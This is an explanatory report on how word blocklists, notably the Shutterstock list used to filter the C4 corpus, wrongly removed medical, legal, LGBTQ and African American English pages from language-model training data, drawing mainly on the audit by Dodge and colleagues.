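# What word blocklists remove by mistake from the text that trains language models

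## What is a word blocklist, and how did one come to filter training text?

A word blocklist is a list of words used to filter text. A program deletes any text that contains an entry on the list. Some builders of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use a blocklist to decide which web pages a model will learn from. The best-documented case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a public collection of English web text that researchers at Google assembled from an April 2019 web crawl. They deleted every page that contained any entry on a list of about 400 words and phrases, many of them sexual. This removed pornography, but a later audit showed that it also removed medical, legal and other pages that were not pornographic.

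### Training text and where it comes from

A language model's training has roughly two phases. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In fine-tuning, its builders adjust the model so that it follows instructions and behaves more predictably. The blocklists in this report filter text before pretraining begins.

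Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, points out that pretraining corpora are too large for people to write, label or review, so builders depend on automatic methods. Corpora have also grown. C4 holds 156 billion tokens, while Apertus, a recent open model from Switzerland, trained on 15.2 trillion, nearly a hundred times as many, according to Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*.

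The usual source of training text is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a small Californian nonprofit of the same name has been building since 2008. By mid-2023 it held about 9.5 petabytes, and each monthly crawl covered three to five billion web addresses. The archive provides each page's code and, separately, the plain text extracted from it. The text from one web address counts as one document, or page. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 had been trained on some version of this archive.

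Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in its archive, both so that people can measure how common it is and because the organization prefers to let each user filter the data. The archive is also not a neutral sample of the web, because the crawler favors domains that many other sites link to. According to Baack, this makes the sites of digitally marginalized communities less likely to be included. Any filter that deletes text from those communities further reduces the small amount collected.

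Model builders therefore filter Common Crawl before training on it. They usually combine several methods:

- Language detection keeps pages in the wanted language, most often English.
- Keywords and simple rules delete a page, or a line of a page, that has some easily checked feature. Word blocklists belong here.
- Trained classifiers score each page, for instance on how closely it resembles Wikipedia, and keep the pages above a chosen score.
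- Deduplication removes repeated text.

Baack found that most model builders use a version of Common Crawl that somebody else has already filtered. One team's choice of word list can therefore affect many models whose makers never looked at the list.

### Precision, recall and false positives

Any such filter will make mistakes, and there are standard ways to count them. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages, and the builder wants to remove only the 50 that are pornographic. A word list deletes 80 pages, of which 40 are pornographic and 40 are not.

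The filter's precision is the share of deleted pages that deserved deletion, here 40 of 80, or 50%. Its recall is the share of pages deserving deletion that it deleted, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The 40 harmless pages it deleted are false positives, also called collateral damage.

The filter deleted 40 of the 950 harmless pages, or about 4%, which a builder with text to spare might accept. But that average can hide much higher rates for some subjects. Suppose 20 of the harmless pages deal with sexual health and the filter deleted 15 of them. The removal rate, the share of a given kind of text that the filter deletes, is then 75% for sexual-health pages and under 3% for the other harmless pages. A model trained on what remains would have seen almost nothing on sexual health. For this reason, studies of blocklists mostly report removal rates for particular kinds of text.

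Measuring a filter's precision and recall also requires deciding which pages it should remove. That decision depends on what the filter is for, and the list used to filter C4 has been used for more than one purpose.

### A list made for search suggestions

The list comes from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs. In 2011 the company added autocomplete to its image search, so the site suggested ways to finish a query as the user typed. An engineer's account, Shutterstock's *feersum in the wild* (2011), focuses on speed. The server had to respond to every keypress, and the prototype handled 2,000 requests a second. Checking suggestions against a fixed list suits such a system because it takes almost no time.

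Shutterstock published its list as the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", which researchers shorten to LDNOOBW. According to the accompanying notes, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), the company had billions of keywords submitted by users and wanted to keep bad words from appearing where they shouldn't. It used the list to filter results from its autocomplete server and recommendation engine. To decide whether to include a word, the maintainers asked, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They added that the answer is subjective and varies with culture, language and place, and that they could only make their best guess.

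The test judges whether a word is suitable as a search suggestion, not whether a text containing it is offensive. A respectable word can fail, since a company may not want to suggest "sex" to a stranger, however many innocent searches begin that way. Wrongly blocking a word does little harm here, because a user who misses a suggestion can type the rest of the word.

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues count 403 entries in the English list. Entries across the collection range from one to five words. The collection has versions for 28 languages and regional varieties, including Klingon, but most are much shorter than the English list: 168 entries for Italian, 66 for German and 14 for Filipino. The English entries include "porn" and "sex" along with slurs against gay and Black people.

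Shutterstock's list is fairly restrained compared with other blocklists. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), a study of language models' vocabularies, used it as a source of bad words partly because it seemed to contain fewer neutral words than the alternatives. The study combined it with a list of 958 words that Google was said to ban. The combined list had 965 different words, so all but seven of Shutterstock's entries were also on the longer list. An unusually careless list therefore probably doesn't explain what C4 lost by mistake.

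Shutterstock released the list under a license that permits reuse and invited additions. Programmers could install it with a single command, and they used it for tasks much like the original one, such as keeping offensive words out of polls or flagging profanity in place names on an online map. These programs check short strings, often a word or two, so one obscene word is good evidence that the whole string is offensive. According to the notes with *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor with over 50,000 words in 75 languages, the original is no longer maintained.

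### How C4 was built

The move from short strings to whole web pages came with C4. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, set out to compare methods of pretraining, and for that they needed a large amount of clean English. Common Crawl's text was not clean. Most of it, they wrote, was gibberish or boilerplate such as menus, error messages and duplicates. They took the text of the April 2019 crawl and applied these rules, given here in the paper's order:

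1. Keep only lines that end in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
2. Delete any page with fewer than five sentences, and any line with fewer than three words.
3. Delete any page that contains any word on the LDNOOBW list.
4. Delete any line that contains the word "Javascript", since many pages carried a warning to switch Javascript on.
5. Delete any page with the phrase "lorem ipsum", the dummy text that designers use to fill a layout.
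6. Delete any page with a curly bracket, which is common in computer code and rare in prose.
7. Where the same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the corpus, keep one copy.
8. Delete any page that a language detector does not classify as English with a probability of at least 0.99.

The rules differ in how much they delete. One deletes only the lines that contain the word "Javascript", but the rule based on the LDNOOBW list deletes a whole page if a listed word occurs in it, even once in a long article. Three other rules (those on short pages, dummy text and curly brackets) also delete whole pages, but they respond to signs that a page is not ordinary prose. Of the eight rules, only the word list can delete a whole page because of a single English word.

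Raffel and colleagues justified the word rule only by listing offensive language, along with placeholder text and source code, as content "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider", which were translation, summarization, answering questions and classifying text. The passage does not mention protecting anyone from an abusive chatbot.

What counts as a mistake depends on the rule's purpose. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the first detailed audit of C4, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) took the rule's target to be hateful, toxic, obscene, sexual or lewd content. By that standard, deleting a frank page of sex advice is fair. The deletion is hard to justify if the standard is usefulness, because the page might well help a model answer questions. Deleting a court ruling or a medical article is a mistake by either standard.

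The same audit made C4 the natural test case for blocklists. Raffel and colleagues had released their scripts, but recreating the corpus with them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues put three finished versions online, including one filtered with every rule except the word list.

| Version | Pages | Tokens | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages before the other rules | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 TB |
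| C4 without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 380 GB |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | 305 GB |

The other rules together removed almost two thirds of the English pages. The word list then removed 30 million of the 395 million pages that were left, or about 8%. These pages were longer than the ones that stayed, averaging about 1,400 tokens against about 430, so removing them cut 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens, or 21%.

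### Where C4 and its rules went next

Raffel and colleagues used C4 to train T5, a family of models with up to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Google later used C4 to train its Switch Transformer. Facebook also used it to train LLaMA, according to *Inside the secret list of websites*, the Washington Post's analysis of the 15 million websites in C4.

The rules have stayed in use longer than those models. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes applying C4's filters, including the removal of pages with toxic words, to web text from another collection, RedPajama, for the multilingual Lucie corpus. Not every corpus that borrows from C4 uses its word list. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first model, lists two large web corpora, FineWeb and RedPajama-V2, as users of similar rules for cleaning up lines, but treats the bad-words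 filter as an optional part of C4's pipeline. One therefore has to check whether each corpus used it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of systems for detecting harmful text, still includes the list among four well-documented filters, under the heading of sexual vocabulary.

Whether a builder should use such a list depends on what it removes besides its target, whether a model trained on the remaining text differs, and whether another filter would catch the same offensive pages while removing less other text. Anyone can find out what the list removed fairly easily by comparing the published versions of C4. Finding out whether models change takes far more resources, because someone has to train one on each version. A fair comparison with another filter requires running both on the same pages and agreeing on which pages should be removed.

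## Why does a list of offensive words remove inoffensive pages?

C4's word filter deletes inoffensive pages because it removes any page that contains a listed word, and many listed words have innocent uses. Long pages are most at risk because they contain more words that might match. The filter also misses hateful text that contains no listed word.

### One match deletes the page

The code that built C4 survives in the revision history of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4*, the corpus's documentation on a site where researchers share datasets. The program goes through each page line by line:

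1. It drops any line that is too short or does not end in a punctuation mark such as a period.
2. It puts the remaining lines into lower case.
3. It searches each line for every entry on the list. An entry matches only if the characters just before and after it are not letters from a to z.
4. At the first match, it discards the whole page.

A listed word in a menu or headline usually doesn't cause a page to be removed, because such lines rarely end in a period and the program has already dropped them. The same word in a full sentence removes the whole page, even if the sentence is in a reader's comment under a news article. The program also converts text to lower case before checking it, so the name Dick matches the listed word "dick".

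The code takes no account of how long the page is. Suppose each word on a page has a probability *p* of being on the list. One word is then harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* words on the page are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The filter deletes the page with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one word in 10,000 is on the list, the risk grows with length as follows:

| Page length | Chance of deletion |
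|---|---|
| 400 words | 4% |
| 1,400 words | 13% |
| 10,000 words | 63% |
| 30,000 words | 95% |

The last row is close to the limit for C4, whose code rejects any page of more than 190,000 characters.

The calculation assumes that listed words occur independently and equally often on every page. In real text, they cluster. A pornographic page may contain fifty listed words, but one is enough for the filter to delete it. For a given number of listed words in a corpus, the filter therefore deletes fewer pages than the formula predicts. The frequency of listed words also depends heavily on the subject. If one word in 100 on a sexual-health page is on the list, a page of only 400 words has a 98% chance of deletion.

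Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word, and C4 fits this pattern. The pages that its word filter deleted averaged about 1,400 tokens, while the surviving pages averaged about 430. By Hugging Face's exact counts, the filter deleted 28.6 million pages, or 7.3%, which would raise the average deleted page to nearly 1,500 tokens. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, a page of 1,400 words would be about three times as likely to be deleted as a page of 430.

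However, length may not explain the whole difference. Erotic stories and court rulings are both long and likely to contain listed words, so the filter would delete many of them even if length had no effect of its own. Separating the effects of length and subject would require comparing pages of the same length on different subjects, which the totals do not allow.

### What is on the list

Most of the list concerns sex. One published copy of the English version has 56 entries from "bollocks" to "dominatrix" in alphabetical order. Going by the meaning that presumably put them on the list, 32 refer to sexual acts, sexual equipment or pornography, and 17 to parts of the body, mostly in slang. Four are slurs, three against lesbians and one against Black people. Two are spellings of "date rape", and one is a general swearword. The mix will differ somewhat in other parts of the alphabet.

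At least eight of the 56 also have a common harmless meaning: "bondage", "butt", "cock", "cocks", "cornhole", "cum", "dick" and "domination". None of the 56 is a neutral name for a group of people.

For sexual and gender minorities, Ramesh, Kumar and KhudaBukhsh (2022), in *Revisiting Queer Minorities in Lexicons*, checked the full list along with eleven other English lists of "inappropriate" words. They collected 115 terms from online glossaries, and two annotators agreed on 28 as pejorative and 87 as not. They then counted how many of these terms each list contained. Five of the twelve show the range:

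| List | Entries | Non-pejorative terms (of 87) | Pejorative terms (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDNOOBW | 403 | 0 | 5 |
| Google Profanity Words | 451 | 0 | 8 |
| Wiktionary | 4,738 | 3 | 15 |
| HurtLex | 5,963 | 6 | 7 |
| CMU Lexicon | 1,383 | 14 | 13 |

Shutterstock's list does well on this measure because it and the Google list were the only two of the twelve with no non-pejorative terms. Across the twelve, "gay" and "queer" appeared more often than "whores". Ramesh and colleagues object that such lists mix words that inflict harm with words for the people harmed. They acknowledge that their counts depend on which 115 terms they chose, though some lists include "gay" regardless of that choice.

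The CMU list would remove many inoffensive pages if it were used to filter whole pages. A copy posted online as *cmu bad words* includes "african", "american", "arab", "asian", "abortion" and "assault". If C4's rule were applied with that list, it would delete almost any news report about the United States.

Shutterstock's list does not include "gay" or "lesbian", yet Dodge and colleagues found that pages with these words were among the most likely to be removed from C4. The cause must be other words on the same pages. One is "sex", which is on the list and which the program also matches in "same-sex", because a hyphen is not a letter. A single full sentence that mentions same-sex marriage is therefore enough to delete a page, which helps explain why the audit found legislative debates on the subject among the deleted text.

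C4's builders could have taken "sex" off the list. *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, a 2023 essay by Orr based partly on an interview with one of them, explains why they didn't. Nobody on the nine-person team was responsible for the dataset or felt able to define harmful web content. Google would not have let them release their own exclusion list. Using an existing public list unaltered also kept their personal opinions out of the corpus and left the list's makers responsible for the choices.

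The interviewee called this "the best bad option", described the filtering as "bone-headed", and said the loss of text about marginalized people was "somewhat expected but not intended". By this account, which one participant gave from memory three years after the event, the builders knew the filter was crude but lacked the time and authority to correct it.

### Innocent uses of listed words

Some listed words have several meanings, and the program cannot determine which one a writer intended. It therefore removes pages that mention a cigarette butt, the novelist Philip K. Dick, debt bondage or the lawn game cornhole. It also removes a biography that says its subject graduated *cum laude*, because the list includes "cum", which is Latin for "with". Orr opens with an illustration of birds, plants and other living things, such as the cock-of-the-rock, a bright orange South American bird. The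 filter would remove pages about them from C4.

An ambiguous entry does more damage the more common it is. Suppose one word occurs on 1,000 pages, 950 of them pornographic, and another occurs on 100,000 pages, 20,000 of them pornographic. If the list contains only the rarer word, 95% of the pages it removes are pornographic. If the builder adds the common word, and no page contains both, that share falls to about 21%. So even if almost every entry on a list is an unmistakable obscenity, most of the pages it removes can be mistakes if it also includes a word like "sex".

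Other innocent matches come from writers who mention an offensive word rather than use it, as when a newspaper reports a slur that a man shouted in the street, a court quotes it in convicting him, or a dictionary marks it as offensive. Text that documents abuse or argues against it often has to quote the abuse. The paper by Dodge and colleagues prints "porn" and "sex" while describing the list, so C4's filter would have deleted it.

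Medical and legal writers also have trouble avoiding listed words, however careful and respectful they are, because some of those words are the standard terms for their subjects. An anatomy page can leave out the slang on the list, but it has no substitute for "clitoris". A charity that advises victims of date rape has to use a term they will recognize and search for.

Whether a word is offensive can also depend on who says it. Some groups have turned slurs against them into terms of friendship or pride. Dodge and colleagues cite research showing that a listed variant of the n-word causes less offense when a Black speaker uses it than when a white speaker does. They also point out that rude language can be friendly in the right company. Web pages seldom state who wrote them or for whom, and C4's program would not use that information anyway. This is probably one reason the filter deleted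 so much African American English.

### Words inside other words, and other languages

The best-known failure of word filters is the Scunthorpe problem. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, from opening accounts because its name contains an obscene word. The Allusionist, a podcast about language, gives other examples: the Yorkshire town of Penistone, the English counties whose names end in "-sex", and the word "specialist", which contains the name of the impotence drug Cialis.

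C4's English text largely avoids this problem because the program requires a non-letter on each side of a match, so "Scunthorpe" and "Middlesex" pass. The mistakes in C4 mostly involve whole words. These are harder to fix because no simple change to the matching rule would distinguish "butt" meaning the end of a cigarette from "butt" meaning buttocks.

The requirement also lets some listed words through. The program treats "swastikas" as a different word from "swastika", and it misses a listed word at the start of a line, where no character comes before it. These gaps may explain some of the 72,000 occurrences of "swastika" that the Washington Post found in C4 even though, as Orr notes, the word is on the list.

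A word on an English blocklist can also be an ordinary word in another language. "Dick" means "thick" in German, and "sex" means "six" in Swedish. An English list would remove a lot of inoffensive text in either language, so a multilingual corpus needs a separate list for each language.

Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, describe mC4, a corpus they built at Google from 71 monthly crawls, covering 101 languages. They changed several of C4's rules to suit other languages. For instance, they no longer required lines to end in English punctuation, since many languages do not use it. They still removed pages with bad words, using Shutterstock's collection of lists.

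*UniMax* (2023), which describes an update of mC4, reports that some listed terms were each removing more than 10% of the pages in their language. These terms were Chinese or Japanese strings that also form part of common, inoffensive words, an example of the Scunthorpe problem. Dropping them from the list more than doubled the Chinese part of the corpus.

Mistaken matches are a risk in Chinese and Japanese because neither language puts spaces between words. The Chinese character 性, for example, can mean "sex", but it also ends many abstract nouns, such as 可能性, "possibility". A list that included 性 would remove pages about almost anything. C4's English matching rule would not prevent this, because it only checks that the characters on either side of a match are not letters from a to z, and Chinese characters always pass that test.

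The same update dropped every term that removed more than 10% of a language's pages. A builder can apply this rule without reading the language, but it catches only the worst mistakes. The entire English list removed less than 10% of C4's pages, so the rule could not have dropped any single English entry, not even "sex".

A second change let a random 0.1% of pages with listed words into the corpus, to give models at least a little exposure to every term. *UniMax* suggests this exposure would help them detect toxic language. But the filter still removes 999 in every 1,000 inoffensive pages that contain a listed word.

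### Why hateful text gets through

A writer can express contempt for a group in polite words. Dodge and colleagues give microaggressions (small, often indirect slights) and innuendo as examples of harmful language that may contain no obviously bad word. C4's filter keeps such text. Its list is also poorly suited to finding hatred because so few of its entries are slurs. According to Orr, the Washington Post found text in C4 from sites associated with white supremacists, opponents of transgender rights and the QAnon conspiracy theory.

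*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this gap can be in a working moderation system. It tested AutoMod, the tool that screens chat messages on the streaming site Twitch. AutoMod uses machine learning, so the results are not direct evidence about a fixed list. But the researchers found that it relied heavily on slurs, and they suspect that Twitch runs a separate blocklist before messages reach AutoMod.

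Researchers set up streams that nobody else could see and had automated accounts post comments from four collections of hateful and harmless text. Two of the collections, one real and one synthetic, focus on implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation. Other accounts recorded which messages appeared in the chat and which AutoMod held back.

At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall, but only 6% and 7% of those in the two collections of implicit hate. It also blocked about 16% of the harmless messages. Just over half of the messages it blocked were hateful. The researchers used a language model to look for swearing in the hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, and found none in 89.8% of them.

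That figure alone does not prove that the absence of slurs was the reason, because messages without slurs may differ in other ways. To test this, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the ordinary names of groups with slurs for the same groups, leaving the rest of each message unchanged. AutoMod then blocked all 110.

The researchers also tested whether AutoMod blocks harmless messages about sensitive subjects. They chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write sentences that used them in an educational or empowering way. Twitch's published rules allow certain otherwise forbidden words when the intent is clearly empowering or affectionate, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These figures show how AutoMod treats people who discuss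 sensitive subjects. The 16% from the main experiment is a better guide to how often it blocks harmless messages in general, because the researchers built this test around phrases likely to trigger AutoMod.

People can also evade this kind of filter by changing the spelling. The researchers altered 50 sensitive phrases in six ways, such as adding spaces or punctuation, and some of the changes cut AutoMod's detection rate from 100% to 4%. It still recognized most altered versions of a few very common slurs, including the n-word. C4's program, by contrast, matches only the exact spellings on its list, so it misses a slur with an asterisk in place of one letter, whether the writer meant to evade a filter or to be polite.

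## What did the blocklist remove from C4?

The word filter removed about 28.6 million pages from C4. Roughly a third of them fell into groups of pages that were mainly sexual. The others covered subjects including medicine, law, religion and infant care. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mention lesbians or gay people, although most of those that researchers read were sexual or offensive. It also removed 42% of the pages that a statistical model labeled as African American English (AAE), against 6.2% of those labeled as White-aligned English.

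All of these findings except the total come from the audit by Dodge and colleagues, and most later claims about blocklists rely on it. For example, *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of AAE in pretraining corpora, calls the filter's effect on AAE "known", citing only this audit.

### Two versions that differ in one rule

The audit compares C4 with a version made without the blocklist, so the blocklist must have removed any page that appears only in that version. AllenAI, the research institute that still offers both versions for download, describes them as identical except for the word filter. Researchers can rarely make such a comparison, because the text removed from a filtered corpus is usually no longer available.

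The comparison covers only pages that survived the other rules, and some of those rules may also affect writers unequally. For example, the rule that drops any line without closing punctuation probably deletes a lot of informal writing. Dodge and colleagues also did not count deletions word by word, so their results don't show how many pages would be kept if only "sex" were taken off the list.

An early version of the audit *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus* (2021) covered only the dialect of the removed pages. The published version added analyses of the pages' topics and of the identities they mention.

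### What the removed pages were about

Nobody can read 28.6 million pages. Dodge and colleagues drew a random sample of 100,000 and had a program sort them into 50 groups, or clusters, by vocabulary. The method works roughly like this:

1. The program gives each word on a page a weight, called TF-IDF, which is high if the word is frequent on that page and rare elsewhere. In its basic form, the weight is the number of times the word occurs on the page, multiplied by the logarithm of (all pages ÷ pages containing the word). A word that occurs five times on a page, and on 1,000 of the 100,000 pages, gets 5 × ln(100), or about 23. The word "the" occurs on practically every page, so its weight is close to zero however often a writer uses it.
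2. Each page is now a list of thousands of weights. A standard technique, principal component analysis, condenses it to a shorter list that keeps most of the differences between pages.
3. A second procedure, *k*-means, starts with 50 points and assigns each page to the nearest one. It moves each point to the average position of its pages, then assigns the pages again, and repeats this until few pages change groups.

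The program doesn't identify each cluster's subject, so people have to work it out from what the pages have in common. The audit's chart helps by listing the top five keywords for each cluster.

Dodge and colleagues found that 16 of the 50 clusters, containing 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. The appendix also lists religion, gaming and infant care. Infant care is easy to explain, since advice on breastfeeding is hard to write without the word "nipple", which is on the list. It is less obvious why gaming pages were removed, and Dodge and colleagues write that the excluded topics "aren't straightforward to predict".

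The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects the 31% figure. Applying that share to all the removed pages gives about 9 million pages in mainly sexual clusters and almost 20 million in the others.

According to the appendix, many clusters correspond to pornography or hate speech. Some of the 34 clusters that were not largely sexual therefore presumably held hateful text, which the audit treated as one of the rule's targets. This is one reason it would be wrong to conclude that 69% of the deletions were mistakes.

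A cluster's label describes its typical page, but *k*-means assigns every page to a cluster, even a page that fits none of them well. An erotic story set in a hospital may share enough vocabulary with medical pages to be grouped with them, and a clinic's page on contraception may be grouped with pornography. If 90% of the pages in the sexual clusters and 15% of the pages elsewhere were really sexual, the true share of sexual pages would be 38%. If those figures were 70% and 5%, it would be 25%. The choice of 50 clusters also matters, because a different number would change the boundaries between them.

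Someone would have to read and judge a sample of pages from each cluster to turn the 31% into a measure of the filter's precision. Even that might not be conclusive, since Dodge and colleagues expect human judges to have trouble agreeing completely on what is inappropriate. The clusters still show that the filter removed whole clusters of pages on subjects with no sexual theme.

### Pages that mention an identity

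In the second analysis, Dodge and colleagues tested whether pages that name certain groups were more likely to be removed. They wrote 22 search patterns for words that refer to gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. One pattern finds "lesbian" and "lesbians", for instance, and another finds "Latino", "Latina" and "Latinx". They calculated each pattern's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with removal, citing Church and Hanks (1990), *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, for the measure.

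PMI compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log [ *P*(word and removal) / ( *P*(word) × *P*(removal) ) ]

Suppose a filter removes 80 of the 1,000 pages in a corpus, or 8%. Of the 20 pages that contain a certain word, it removes 8, or 40%. Pages with the word are therefore removed at five times the overall rate. The word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with removal is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.6. A PMI of zero would mean that pages with the word are removed at the overall rate, and a negative PMI would mean that they are removed less often.

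The five highest-scoring words in the audit all describe sexual orientation: "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual", in that order. The pattern for "Latino" and "Latina" has the next highest score. The lowest scores, starting from the bottom, are for "European", "white", "straight", "Christian", "black" and "African American".

"Heterosexual" ranks third from the top and "straight" third from the bottom, although both can name the same orientation. A likely explanation is that "heterosexual" mostly turns up in text about sex, while "straight" mostly turns up in text about roads, hair and poker. Hostility to a minority can't explain the difference. Several other low scores also involve words with more than one meaning. The patterns for "black" and "white" match colors too, so their scores are weak evidence of how the filter treated pages that discuss race. "African American"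 has no such second meaning, and its low rank suggests that the filter did not single out pages that mention Black Americans by that name. In the dialect analysis, the filter removed pages written in AAE at a much higher rate.

The removed pages are also longer than average, which raises the scores. They make up only 7% of the pages in the version of C4 made without the blocklist, but hold 21% of its tokens. If a rare word were scattered evenly through all the text, with no connection to sex or to any group of people, about 21% of the pages containing it would be removed, nearly three times the average rate. Its PMI would be about 1.1 in natural logarithms. Dodge and colleagues do not state which logarithm they used, but their chart runs from 0 to 2.5, so a score near the middle may reflect little more than page length. The order of the words is more informative than how far their scores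 are from zero.

A high PMI does not show that the filter made mistakes. "Lesbian" is a common label for a category of pornography, so even a perfect filter would remove many pages containing it. Dodge and colleagues therefore read some of the removed pages. Of those mentioning "lesbian", 22% were non-offensive or non-sexual, as were 36% of those mentioning "gay". Several of these inoffensive pages were about same-sex relationships, such as marriage and dating. The paper describes the sample as 50 pages, which probably means 50 for each word, since the percentages would then equal whole numbers of pages (11 and 18).

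Most of the pages they read were the kind of text the filter was meant to catch. By their judgment, the filter's precision was 78% on pages mentioning "lesbian" and 64% on pages mentioning "gay". With only 50 pages, each figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. It is also unclear from the phrase "non-offensive or non-sexual" how they counted a frank but friendly page about sex.

Besides the filter's precision, someone worried about these pages would want to know what share of the inoffensive pages mentioning lesbians it removed, which depends on how many it left alone. Suppose 1,000 pages contain the word and the filter removes 400. Going by the hand check, 88 of those 400 are inoffensive. If all 600 surviving pages are inoffensive too, the filter has removed 88 of 688 inoffensive pages, or 13%. If it removed 700 pages instead, the same calculation gives 34%. Both are well above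 the 7.3% removal rate for C4 as a whole, but a 13% loss is moderate and a 34% loss is severe. Dodge and colleagues published the PMI only as a chart and read none of the surviving pages, so the real figure remains unknown, although the two public versions of C4 contain everything needed to find it.

### Pages in African American English and other varieties

Dodge and colleagues wanted to know whether the filter silences minority authors. They considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to determine who wrote each page, so their third analysis measured dialect instead.

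Dodge and colleagues used an existing model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data on race and ethnicity. The model estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of four categories: African American English (AAE), Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English, and a remaining category originally intended for Asian-aligned English. They ran it on every page of both versions of C4, labeled each page with its most probable category, and compared the removal rates across categories.

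| Label | Pages removed by the blocklist | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The blocklist removed pages labeled African American English (AAE) at nearly seven times the rate of pages labeled White-aligned, and pages labeled Hispanic-aligned at about five times the rate. The labels come from a model trained on tweets, which may not identify AAE accurately on web pages. This is a much more serious concern than sampling error, which doesn't apply because the analysis covers whole corpora.

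C4 has 365 million pages, so the 0.07% share for AAE in the last column is roughly 260,000 pages. If the filter removed 42% of the pages labeled AAE, there were about 440,000 before it ran, and it deleted about 180,000. Without the blocklist, AAE would have made up about 0.11% of the corpus, which is still too little for C4 to be representative of how Americans write.

By the same arithmetic, pages labeled AAE make up less than 1% of everything the filter removed. More than 20 million of the deleted pages carried the White-aligned label. Someone concerned about fairness between groups will look mainly at the 42% removal rate for AAE pages, but most of the useful text lost was in White-aligned English.

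The published figures do not quite agree. Weighting the four removal rates by the number of pages in each category gives an overall rate of about 6.3%, but by Hugging Face's counts the filter deleted 7.3% of all pages, a difference of nearly 4 million pages. Perhaps the model failed to label some pages, or the team worked from slightly different counts. An error of this size could shift the rate for White-aligned English by about a percentage point, but that rate would still be far below 42%.

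A more important limit is that the team read removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay" but none of the removed AAE pages. The 42% removal rate includes any pornographic or hateful pages labeled AAE, so the audit doesn't show how many of the deleted pages were harmless. Many probably were, given the friendly uses of the listed n-word variant.

### The recommendation against blocklists

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web text, because a list misses hateful or lewd text that avoids the listed words and deletes harmless text, much of it by or about minorities.

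They classify this deletion as an allocational harm, meaning that a system gives some group less of a benefit than others receive. Models trained on a corpus that leaves out text by and about certain people "will perform poorly" on such text, they argue, so those people will get less out of tools like machine translation and search. They add that the exclusion worsens existing racial inequality based on language and the stigma attached to LGBTQ+ people.

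The audit measured the removal of text, and worse model performance is an inference from that. Dodge and colleagues call it "a direct consequence" of the removal, but they did not train one model on each version of C4 and compare the two. The inference is reasonable, because models generally do worse on kinds of text they have rarely seen. The size of the effect is harder to guess, and only a training experiment can settle it. AAE fell from about 0.11% of the corpus to 0.07%, and a model may handle it badly at either level. Enough text about sexual health or same-sex marriage may have survived for a model to learn the basics.

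Dodge and colleagues were more cautious about another finding in the same paper. They gave 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions. Each question made the model choose between people from two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was the bad driver, without giving it any information that would settle the answer. The model's choices were favorable to "Jewish" 67.1% of the time and to "Arab" 37.0% of the time. The team then looked at paragraphs in C4 containing either word. Of the words expressing a clear sentiment, 73.2% were positive in the "Jewish" paragraphs and 65.7% in the "Arab" ones. Both results were more favorable to "Jewish", but Dodge and colleagues wrote that they had not shown a causal link between the text and the model's bias. Their claim about blocklists deserved the same caveat, because they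 had no model results to support it. The UnifiedQA experiment doesn't test that claim, because T5 was trained on C4 after the blocklist had been applied, and they had no model trained without the blocklist to compare it with.

The appendix records one effect of the filter on a real model. T5 splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000. Raffel and colleagues drew the English part of that vocabulary from the filtered C4, so it lacks the listed words, and T5 splits "sex" into "s" and "ex". A model can still learn a word's meaning from its pieces if they appear together often enough in its training text, but the filter had also deleted nearly every page from which T5 could have learned "sex" this way.

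Dodge and colleagues do not say what a builder would gain or lose by following their recommendation. Without the list, C4 would have contained the roughly 9 million pages in the mainly sexual clusters, plus any hateful text in the others. They did not test another way of removing these pages, or whether a shorter list would have removed most of them while deleting fewer harmless pages. Their case is strongest against using a list without checking what it removes. They also recommend that anyone who builds a corpus from the web document what the filters removed as well as what they kept. If Google's researchers had done this in 2019, they would probably have found the medical and legal pages by skimming a few hundred of the deleted ones.

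## How firm is the evidence on African American English?

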